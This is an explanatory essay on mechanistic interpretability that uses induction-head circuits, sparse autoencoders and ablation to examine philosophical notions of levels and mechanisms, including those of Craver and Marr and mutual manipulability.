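# Levels of mechanism in neural networks, and how components are compared across layers and training

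## What are features, circuits and mechanisms in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Because nobody writes the steps of the computation, a developer can know everything about the training procedure and still not know how the finished network arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's work as three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

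Much depends on how a network is divided into parts. Researchers have used single neurons, attention heads, directions in activation space, and groups of any of these. They describe these parts as being at different levels, and compare them across layers and stages of training. It is hard to judge whether these descriptions and comparisons have a definite meaning without knowing what the parts are.

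### The transformer

Most of this research is about transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that the network looks up in a table. From then on there is one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. It passes through a fixed sequence of layers, and each layer adds to it:

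stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Attention, which the network divides among several heads, moves information from one position to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no computation itself, where what an early layer writes stays until a later layer cancels it. A part in layer 1 can therefore act directly on a part in layer 5.

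*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small language model with 127 million weights in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and an MLP with 2,688 neurons, and the residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

Weights change only during training. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text, so they differ with every input. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. An attention head is a set of weights, so researchers can locate it in the checkpoint file. Other candidate parts exist only as patterns in the activations and are harder to locate.

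A head works as follows. Write xᵢ for the stream vector at position i. The head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. It computes a query Qxᵢ for the position that will receive information and a key Kxⱼ for each position j that might supply it (j can be i itself or anything earlier). The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

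Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

When aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that the head attends from i to j. Q and K appear only in the proportions, and V and O only in what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues therefore divide every head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the information comes from, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. To illustrate the split, they imagine running a model that has attention but no MLPs, recording all the attention proportions, and then running it again with those proportions frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in the QK circuits.

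### Why neurons are poor units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is a problem for treating neurons as the natural parts of a network, as early interpretability work did. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more things than it has dimensions, by giving each one a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own and letting the directions overlap a little. Take a space with two neurons and three directions spread evenly around a circle:

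d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only d₂ is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The first neuron's value is −1, but it would also be −1 if d₃ were active instead, so that neuron alone can't distinguish the two cases. The dot products of the activation with d₁, d₂ and d₃ can. They are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves (0, 2, 0), the correct strengths of the three directions.

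A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same thing at scale, and it learns the directions from data. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is that feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds when active. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(z₁ + … + zₘ), which pushes most of the z's to zero. It also holds the decoder vectors at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the z's and lengthening the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives four to eight times the width of the stream as a standard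 dictionary size for the middle layers, or about 3,000 to 6,000 features for a stream of 768 numbers.

The toy case also shows why overlapping directions work well only when activity is sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. If d₁ and d₂ are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The method still picks out the right pair, but at half their true strength.

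Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, so polysemanticity alone does not establish superposition. They also warn that many of the features an SAE returns may play no causal role in the network. An SAE produces a sparse list of directions for any activations it is trained on, so researchers need a separate test to learn whether the network uses those directions. An ordinary SAE covers one place in one layer of one checkpoint, while a variant called the crosscoder covers several layers or checkpoints together.

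The word "feature" is used both for a property that a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, introduce features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons, give a curve detector as an example, and then formally define features as directions in activation space. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace this confusion to blurring a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is the external condition it represents. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, so that a feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations and the curve is what it represents.

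The distinction matters for any comparison between layers or checkpoints. Two features may represent the same thing but be different vehicles, with different decoder vectors and different downstream effects. A direction may also persist through training while what it represents drifts.

### A circuit that continues repeated text

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. Barez and colleagues formally define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. The nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and the edges represent the flow of information.

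The best-studied example continues repeated text. Given the tokens "a b c a b", it predicts "c". Two attention heads in different layers do this together, as Elhage and colleagues worked out in models with only two layers:

1. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from every position to the one just before it. At "c" it attends to the first "b" and writes that token's identity into the stream. The stream at "c" now also carries the information "preceded by b".
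2. An induction head in the later layer computes its keys from the stream, so its key at "c" reflects the "b" that came before. At the final "b" its query matches that key, and the head attends to "c".
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "c".

The trick lies in the keys, which the previous-token head shifts by one position. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones.

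An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot build this circuit, because the shift has to be in the stream before the induction head forms its keys. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models learned to make much better use of earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did. The circuit apparently needs its earlier layer only for the shift, which something other than a head can supply.

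Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour alone. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They chose this definition because analysing the weights directly is much harder in large models with MLPs. The definition doesn't require a previous-token head, so a head could qualify however its keys get information about the preceding token.

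Exact copying is an idealised description of what induction heads do. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can implement a softer rule, in which contexts match to a degree instead of having to repeat exactly. Olsson and colleagues also observed that heads that pass their strict test take part in much more abstract pattern completion. The label "continues repeated text" describes the simplest thing these heads do, but probably not everything they do.

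### Testing a part by removing or replacing it

An attention pattern suggests what a head does. To test whether the model depends on that head, researchers can use ablation, which means removing a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance at predicting sequences of synthetic tokens. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of other heads, picked at random, made little difference, which suggests that the drop wasn't just the effect of damaging the model.

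The choice of replacement value also matters. Fittschen and colleagues studied a previous-token head in layer 1 of their model and an induction head in layer 5, counting layers from 0. They scored how strongly each head showed its characteristic attention pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then interfered with the MLP in layer 0.

| Output of the layer-0 MLP | Previous-token head | Induction head |
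|---|---|---|
| intact | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| replaced by its average over text | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Zeroing this MLP disrupts both attention patterns and the copying, but replacing its output with its average restores the patterns and most of the copying. That average is a constant that carries no information about the particular tokens. The previous-token head needs a fixed vector so that its attention can depend only on position, and the MLP happens to supply one. Ablation doesn't settle whether the MLP is a component of the circuit or only provides a constant the circuit needs to run, like a radio's power supply.

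Activation patching is a more delicate intervention. Instead of deleting a component's activations, the researcher swaps in the activations that the same component had on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components S as a difference:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with the activations of S replaced)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the gap between two logits. Suppose the normal input is "a b c a b" and the other is "a b d a b". If patching the induction head's output at the final "b" from the "d" run into the "c" run moves the prediction from "c" towards "d", then that head carries the information about which token to repeat.

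Neither method gives a complete inventory. Networks often have redundant pathways, so removing a component that contributes to a behaviour may change that behaviour very little. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, leaving the rest to components outside the circuit.

### Mechanisms, and two questions

Philosophers of science had an account of such explanations well before researchers began analysing transformers. Williams and colleagues adopt a version in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite a similar definition from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. The induction circuit fits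 both definitions. The phenomenon is the continuation of repeated text, the entities are the heads, and their activities are attending and copying. The organisation consists of the order of the layers and the connection between the heads, in which the induction head computes its keys using the previous-token head's output.

Mechanisms can also nest. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a brain, whose firing is a simple activity in one mechanism but also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. The philosopher Carl Craver bases his definition of levels on this nesting. A circuit diagram does not show nesting, because its edges represent information passing from one node to another and it has no edge for "is part of". One could draw the induction head as a single node or draw its QK and OV circuits as two nodes, and the formalism would not mark these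 drawings as different in level.

It is not obvious whether an induction head and a previous-token head are at the same level. Both are attention heads in the same circuit, but they sit in different layers, and the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. Early studies of image networks found edge detectors in the first layers and detectors of more complex patterns in later ones, which can make later layers seem like higher levels in a hierarchy.

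An induction head in a model's final checkpoint may not have been an induction head in an early one. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed through training, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before then, each head was already in the same layer and had the same number of weights, but it was not yet an induction head. Induction heads also don't always form in the same place in the architecture. Fittschen and colleagues trained three models whose layers began with identical random weights, varying only the token vectors, the tokenizer and the order of the data. All three formed induction heads, but no two had one in the same place.

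## What does "level" mean, and is a layer a level?

Whether the previous-token head and the induction head are at the same level depends on what "level" means, and the word has several established meanings. Craver, in *Levels* (2015), separates them with three questions:

- The relata question: what kinds of item does this use of the word sort into levels?
- The relations question: what makes two items differ in level?
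- The placement question: what puts two items at the same level?

In an American high school, the items at each level are students. Seniors are at a higher level than juniors because they are further through school, and students in the same year are at the same level. When a biologist says that cells are at a higher level than molecules, the items are physical things, and cells are higher because they consist of molecules. These two uses are easy to tell apart, but Craver worries about more similar uses, where people apply a conclusion about one to the other without noticing.

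Some philosophers would give up the general notion of levels. Markus Eronen, for example, thinks the specific notions of scale and composition are more useful, according to *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024). Craver thinks the metaphor is too basic to abandon and that we should assess each use of it separately.

| Sense of "level" | What it sorts | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level | In a network |
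|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | objects | being larger | being of similar size | a head is above a neuron |
| Part and whole | things and their activities | having the other as a part | no full answer | an MLP is above its own neurons |
| Oppenheim and Putnam's ladder | every kind of thing in nature | consisting of things from the rung below | being on the same rung | perhaps weights, neurons, layers, network |
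| Wimsatt's prototype | objects, theories, techniques, sciences | a cluster of typical features, such as size and composition | enough of the cluster, such as interacting mostly with each other | unclear |
| Marr's levels | questions about one system | asking about what the lower level implements | being the same kind of question | "what does it compute?" is above "by what steps?" |
| Abstraction | descriptions | leaving out more detail | leaving out the same detail | "attends one position back" is above the exact attention proportions |
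| Processing | units that process information | coming later in the flow | being at the same stage | layer 5 is above layer 1 |
| Content | what features represent | being more abstract or complex | being similarly abstract | "face" is above "edge" |

### Sizes, parts and ladders

In a transformer whose stream is 768 numbers wide, with heads of width 64, a neuron has 1,536 weights (768 to read from the stream and 768 to write to it) and a head has 196,608. If levels are ordered by size, every head is at a higher level than every neuron, even though no neuron is part of a head. With part-whole levels, a neuron is below the MLP that contains it, but neither above nor below any head. They leave the placement question almost unanswered, because two things can be at the same part-whole level only if neither is part of the other, and as Craver points out, that is true of most pairs of things.

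In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed a single set of six levels for all of nature: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Each level had its own science, and the sciences of lower levels were to explain those of higher ones. Craver objects that sciences and levels don't match one to one. Anatomists and electrophysiologists both study cells, while neuroscience alone studies things ranging from ions to behaviour. He also warns against generalising from particular things to kinds. Hearts are parts of organisms, but a puffin's heart is not at a lower part-whole level than an elephant, because it is not part of the elephant.

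Weights, neurons, layers and the whole network form a similar hierarchy because the designer nested each inside the next. The induction circuit has no place in this hierarchy. It combines one head from an early layer with one from a later layer, so it is not a layer, doesn't fit inside one, and doesn't consist of layers. Synapses present the same problem in biology. In Craver's description, a synapse consists of part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them, so it is neither a cell nor a part of a cell.

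In 1976 William Wimsatt replaced the ladder with a branching tree and gave a looser account of levels, a prototype with ten typical features, not all of which have to be present. Things at higher levels tend to be larger and to consist of things at lower levels. Causes tend to act between items at the same level, and a given theory or instrument tends to deal with one level. Craver objects that the list collects features from several different uses of the word "level", and that these features don't always occur together. A five-millimetre louse can attach itself to a thirteen-metre whale, so causes do cross size levels. How often they do is an empirical question, and Craver notes that nobody had tested Wimsatt's hypothesis about it.

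Levels of abstraction are the easiest levels to create. Robertson and Wilson call them descriptive levels and find them uninformative for this reason, since even dropping a decimal place from a measurement creates a new one. Similarly, rounding every activation in a network to two digits gives a more abstract description of the network but explains nothing about how it works.

### Layers are stages of processing

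Craver's example of levels of processing is early vision, where information passes from the retina to a relay station in the brain and on to the visual cortex. What orders these units is the direction of flow. Transformer layers fit this sense exactly, as one can see by writing out a model with two layers, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does. Let x₀ be the stream at the start, and let A₁, M₁, A₂ and M₂ be what the attention and the MLP of each layer add to it:

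after layer 1: x₁ = x₀ + A₁ + M₁

after layer 2: x₂ = x₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

The first layer's attention computes A₁ from x₀ alone, and its MLP computes M₁ from the sum of two terms, x₀ + A₁. The second layer's attention takes a sum of three terms, its MLP takes four, and the final step that produces the logits takes five. This gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 direct connections, each carrying information from an earlier step to a later one. A₁ and A₂ are separate terms in the final sum, and A₁ is an input to the second layer rather than a part of it.

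One way to check whether one component is part of another is to delete the supposed whole. If a researcher deletes the second layer, the first layer still computes the same numbers, whereas deleting an MLP also deletes its neurons. Causation gives another check. On a principle that Craver takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a cause and its effect must not overlap, so, for example, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half. The previous-token head influences where the induction head attends by supplying information for its keys. If the previous-token head's activity were part of the induction head's activity, it could not also be an ordinary cause of it.

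Treating layers as levels would also reverse Wimsatt's prototype, in which things interact mostly with others at their own level. Heads in the same layer all compute from the same stream, so they cannot affect one another while the model processes a text. A head can only affect heads in later layers.

Loose naming can make a layer look like a level. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) uses "induction head" both for a circuit of two heads and for the second of those heads. The first head, called the previous-token head, is part of the "induction head" only in the first usage. Similarly, people sometimes say "layer 5" when they mean everything the network has computed up to layer 5. Layer 1 is part of that computation, but it is not part of layer 5 itself.

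### "Low-level" and "high-level" features

Interpretability researchers often call an edge detector a low-level feature and a face detector a high-level one. "Level" here usually refers to what the feature represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a text about Michael Jordan. One layer may detect "Michael Jordan" and another "sport", and the two may combine into the "higher-level concept" of a discussion about basketball. That concept is more abstract than the person. The feature that represents it is another direction in the activations, which becomes active when the other two features do but does not have them as parts.

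Images make this mistake easier because the things represented can be parts and wholes. An eye is part of a face, but that doesn't make an eye detector part of a face detector, any more than it makes the word "eye" part of the word "face". The face detector may well use the eye detector's output, but that makes the eye detector an earlier stage of processing, not a part of the face detector.

In image networks, higher-level content is often found in later layers, which is probably why people confuse the two senses of "level". The match is less close in language models. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite work from 2019 in which high-level semantic properties were easiest to read from the activations in a transformer's middle layers, and harder to read in both the early and the late ones. Here "high-level" must describe the content, not the position of the layer.

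### Marr's levels

The computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. He and his colleagues illustrated this with a cash register, which computes addition. The register could represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, each with its own steps for adding, and either gears or a silicon chip could carry out those steps.

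The induction circuit can be described in the same way:

- Computational: if the current token has occurred before, predict the token that followed it. This pays off, as Olsson and colleagues note, as long as the early part of a text is representative of the later part.
- Algorithmic: mark each position with the identity of the token before it, find the position whose mark matches the current token, and copy the token at that position.
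- Implementation: a head in one layer, a head in a later layer, and the particular numbers in their weight matrices.

Different algorithms can perform the same computation. The tutorial *Induction heads* describes a second algorithm for continuing repeated text, which uses pointer arithmetic. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head attends to the position right after it. Heads of this kind seem to form less easily. The two algorithms are rival explanations of any single circuit, so a researcher has to find out which one it uses. Both are compatible with the statement that the circuit continues repeated text. Robertson and Wilson distinguish levels of explanation by this pattern: candidate explanations tend to exclude each other within a level but need not across levels.

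A network's behavior can always be explained at the implementation level, but the explanation is seldom useful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a record of every step a network computes on an input is a formal proof that the input leads to the resulting output. Such a record is far too long to enlighten anyone. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a more compact explanation. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement an induction head.

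The three descriptions above are all about the whole circuit, so Marr's levels are not parts of one another. The circuit's parts include the previous-token head and the induction head, but not its algorithm. Craver makes the general point that an algorithm is neither located inside the computation nor one of its stages. Craver therefore counts Marr's levels as levels of realization, where the same thing has both the higher-level property and the lower-level one. What an algorithm computes also depends on context. An algorithm that subtracts can be used to divide if the numbers it works on are logarithms.

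### Where researchers put networks on Marr's scale

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about what belongs at each level. He et al. put neurons, heads, weights and layers at the implementation level and sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell et al. (2025) put both sparse autoencoders and induction heads at the implementation level. They seem to classify methods by where the evidence comes from. Their algorithmic methods infer representations from behaviour, as cognitive psychologists do, and any method that examines the network's internals counts as implementation.

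Craver asks what kinds of things a scheme of levels sorts. Marr's levels sort questions, so a tool or component need not have one fixed place among them. For example, an SAE's dictionary helps answer the algorithmic question of what the network represents, while its decoder vectors help answer the implementation question of which patterns of activations represent it.

The disagreement also reflects a real difficulty in separating the levels. Ku and colleagues say that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. He and colleagues suspect that this line is weaker in artificial networks than in brains, because biological complexity offers many more ways to implement a given algorithm. They admit that the line between computation and algorithm can also move. For example, some image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. One researcher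 may say that both compute the same thing, object recognition, by different algorithms, while another may say that the network computes something else, recognition by texture. He and colleagues think either researcher may be justified.

Counting algorithms is just as hard. Some small networks learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had found two circuits for it, both of which represent the two numbers as points on a circle. The "clock" circuit adds the two angles, and the "pizza" circuit takes the midpoint between the two points. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these apparently different algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, in which each neuron responds when the answer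 falls in a certain group of candidates, and combining the groups singles out the right answer. They compare this to a search procedure that stays the same whether the programmer stores its data in a linked list or a queue. Whether the networks share an algorithm thus depends on how much detail the description leaves out. Marr's algorithmic level itself contains levels of abstraction, and his framework has no rule for choosing among them.

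Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use four levels, reviving one that Marr had proposed with Tomaso Poggio in 1976. Between the algorithm and the implementation they put primitives, the basic operations from which the system builds its algorithms. Their example is recalling that the capital of France is Paris:

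1. The computational level specifies the task: given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), supply the missing attribute.
2. One candidate algorithm boosts the attributes that go with the subject, the relation and the two together, adds up the boosts, and picks the attribute with the highest total.
3. The primitive behind each boost may be a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern and a value supplies the information that goes with it.
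4. MLPs or attention layers can implement such a memory.

Vilas and colleagues hold that these levels of explanation are orthogonal to levels of neural organisation, such as single neurons and whole populations of them. In other words, how finely a researcher divides the network is a separate choice from which of the four questions the researcher asks. In practice each choice constrains the other, as they acknowledge, because the parts a researcher picks limit which algorithms those parts could carry out. Still, one can put Marr's three questions to a circuit and then put them again to one of its heads:

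| | What does it compute? | By what steps? | With what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The induction circuit | the token that followed the last match | mark, match, copy | two heads in different layers |
| The previous-token head | the identity of the preceding token | attend one position back, copy what is there | its Q, K, V and O matrices |

Moving to the right changes the question we ask about the same thing, and moving down takes us from a whole to one of its parts.

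## When does one component of a network sit at a lower level than another?

To call a head a lower-level part of a circuit is to claim more than that the head lies inside the circuit. The head must also contribute to what the circuit does. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, put this contribution at the centre of their definition:

- X is at a lower level than S exactly when X is a component in the mechanism for something that S does.
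- X is a component in that mechanism exactly when it belongs to the entities and activities whose organisation makes S do this.

The eye, for example, turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. The lens and the retina are components in that mechanism, so they are one level below the eye. The retina's activity has its own mechanism, whose components include rod cells. A rod cell's response to light has another mechanism, which starts with the protein rhodopsin. Researchers stop decomposing when they reach parts that they find unproblematic or have no tools to take apart. Most decompositions have only a few levels.

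The induction circuit continues repeated text. The previous-token head and the induction head are components of the mechanism for this activity, so both are one level below the circuit. The induction head attends to a match and copies what is there. This activity also has a mechanism, whose components are the head's QK and OV circuits, so those circuits are one level below the head. These relations don't put either head below the other, but whether that puts them at the same level is a separate question.

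### Levels belong to one mechanism and one phenomenon

This definition orders components only within a single mechanism, so there is no answer to whether an induction head's QK circuit is at a lower level than an MLP that plays no part in continuing repeated text.

Levels are also relative to a phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, say that a worm has mechanisms only for the things it does, not a mechanism as such. The same is true of a language model, where an attention head may be a component in the mechanism for continuing repeated text but irrelevant to the mechanism for adding numbers. A neuron that contributes to neither is still part of its MLP, but it is not at a lower level than either mechanism.

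Interpretability researchers face this relativity whenever they choose a dataset. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers look for a task's circuit, but the task is a human concept specified only through examples. They also usually assume, without saying so, that a single mechanism performs the whole task. If a model used one set of heads to continue repeated names and another to continue repeated numbers, a dataset that mixed the two would yield one circuit, and all the heads would wrongly appear to be components of the same mechanism.

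### Changing the part and changing the whole

Philosophers call the contribution that makes a part a component constitutive relevance. Craver's test for it, which he published in 2007, is mutual manipulability. Take the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. One of its touch neurons is a component in the mechanism for this reversal if:

1. the neuron is part of the worm;
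2. some change to the neuron's firing changes the reversal;
3. some change to the reversal changes the neuron's firing.

A researcher can check condition 2 from the bottom up, by destroying or stimulating the neuron and watching the worm. To check condition 3, the researcher works from the top down, for example by tapping the worm's head and recording from the neuron. If neither manipulation has an effect, the neuron is irrelevant to the behavior.

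The conclusion is less clear when only one of the two interventions works. Craver and colleagues call such cases undecided. However, Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote a passage where Craver uses such a case to rule a part out. Blood flow in the brain changes when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the change doesn't prevent the performance, so Craver concludes that blood flow isn't a component. Baumgartner and Casini infer that he needed the test to exclude parts as well as include them.

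For the induction circuit, the bottom-up half is ablation. Small models fell to chance on sequences of synthetic tokens when researchers zeroed all their induction heads. For the top-down half, a researcher can change the text so that there is nothing to continue, and watch the heads. There is more than one way to do this, as an idealised version of the circuit shows:

| Text | Previous-token head writes at the third token | Induction head attends from the last token to | Circuit predicts |
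|---|---|---|---|
| a b c a b | "preceded by b" | the third token | c |
| a b c d e | "preceded by b" | no match | nothing |
| a x c a b | "preceded by x" | no match | nothing |

The induction head's activity changes in both cases. The previous-token head's output at the third token changes only if the researcher replaces the second token. Replacing the last two tokens doesn't affect it, since attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. Where the previous-token head attends doesn't change in either case, because it attends one position back whether or not the text repeats. Condition 3 requires only some change, so the previous-token head meets it. But a researcher who replaced only the last two tokens, or recorded only attention, could easily conclude that it fails.

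### The objection that interventions on wholes are fat-handed

Craver borrowed his notion of manipulation from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, because otherwise a change in Y might have nothing to do with X.

Wholes and parts can't meet this requirement. Any change in the worm's reversal is also a change in some of the activities that make it up, so an intervention on the reversal acts on those activities directly. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, consider three ways to picture the intervention:

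- It changes the whole, which then changes the part.
- It changes the part, which then changes the whole.
- It changes both directly.

The first two require causation between a whole and its own part, which is impossible if causes and effects must not overlap. The third breaks Woodward's rule. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed, meaning it changes more than the variable it targets.

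For example, in the space with two neurons and three directions, a feature with direction d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and strength 2 gives the neurons the values −1 and 1.73. Removing the feature sets both neurons to zero. No intervention can change the feature's strength without changing at least one neuron, because that strength is a function of the neurons' values at the same moment. The feature being active consists in the neurons having those values, so the neurons don't cause it to be active.

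Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, describes the problem as an inconsistency between Woodward's theory, Craver's test and the arguments against causation between levels. He thinks the conflict is only apparent, and uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels relate without causing one another. Baumgartner and Gebharter also treat fat-handedness as evidence. If a part and a whole are mutually manipulable, and every intervention on the whole also directly affects some of its parts, they argue that constitution is the best explanation. This inference supports a claim about levels only indirectly.

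### Matched experiments on a process

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole while leaving its parts alone. They reply that the experiments never involved such an intervention. A researcher who taps the worm's head acts on the input to the reversal, not on the reversal as a whole. They therefore redraw the mechanism as a process that runs from an input to an output, with the components in between, and replace mutual manipulability with matched interlevel experiments. Four conditions are together enough to show that something is a component:

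- **Inhibition:** when the researcher provides the input but blocks the component, the output changes or disappears.
- **Stimulation:** when the researcher activates the component directly, the output occurs.
- **Activation:** when the researcher provides the input and the output occurs, the component becomes active too.
- **Matching:** the activity that the researcher blocks or stimulates is the same kind of activity, in an overlapping range of strengths, as the activity that occurs when the process runs by itself.

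The matching condition is needed because one variable can have different effects at different strengths. Brushing the worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster, and driving the neuron hard enough can kill it. But brushing never makes the neuron fire fast enough to die, so these two results don't make the neuron's firing a link between brushing and cell death.

Zeroing a component can break the matching condition. For example, zeroing the first MLP in Fittschen and colleagues' model disrupted both heads, but averaging its output did not. An MLP is very unlikely to output all zeros on ordinary text, so zeroing tests the heads under conditions that don't normally occur. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) quantifies this concern by treating each ablation as a dose and comparing the doses from zeroing and averaging with the range the network normally produces.

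That MLP also resembles Craver and colleagues' example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Without the bracket, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component, which is one reason they present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. By the same reasoning, the MLP is a component of the induction circuit, even though it supplies only a constant. Craver and Bechtel were more cautious, writing that a part whose removal causes a deficit may be only a background condition if it doesn't interact with the rest of the system. The MLP's constant does enter the previous-token head's computation, so the MLP seems closer to the bracket than to a background condition.

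### Does this turn parts into causes?

On Craver and colleagues' account, a component is something that lies causally between the input and the output. They compare this to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) argues that this comparison concedes too much, because the new account avoids the incoherence only by replacing the hierarchy of parts and wholes with a sequence of causes in time. She reviews classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, and finds that those meeting the four conditions establish mediation and don't need a constitutive interpretation. She doesn't think this undermines mechanistic research, whose strength, in her view, is its methods for investigating complex causal structures.

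Baumgartner and Casini make a similar criticism. If the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, tapping the worm doesn't change it. Changing it would require rewiring the worm. Likewise, typing a different prompt doesn't change the phenomenon, though retraining the model may. They also point out that failing the four conditions doesn't rule a part out as a component.

In Craver and colleagues' account of levels, the reversal is the organised activity of its components, so each component's activity remains part of a larger process. This seems right, but the experiments don't establish it, because researchers have already settled what counts as the whole by choosing where the process begins and ends.

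The choice of where the process starts matters for the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does when tokens repeat. If the process starts with the tokens and ends with the head's attention, the previous-token head lies in between and so counts as one level below the induction head. If the process starts with the stream that the induction head receives, the previous-token head is outside the process and is only a cause. Mutual manipulability excluded the first result by requiring X to be part of S. Craver and colleagues drop that condition as unnecessary because they let S stand for whatever takes part in the activity. For heads, it is better to keep the condition and start the process at the head's own input.

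Betweenness can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, the whole residual stream after layer 3 changes when the text changes, and overwriting it changes the prediction. It lies between the input and the output of everything the model does, so it would count as a component of every mechanism, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from that about how any of them works.

### Patching already measures mediation

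Activation patching comes very close to this test. It replaces a head's activation on one text with its activation on another and measures how much the output changes. The output stays the same if both texts produce the same activation in the head, or if the output doesn't depend on the head. A change therefore shows that the text affects the head and that the head affects the output. Patching also tends to do better than zeroing on the matching condition, because the head produces the swapped-in activation on some text.

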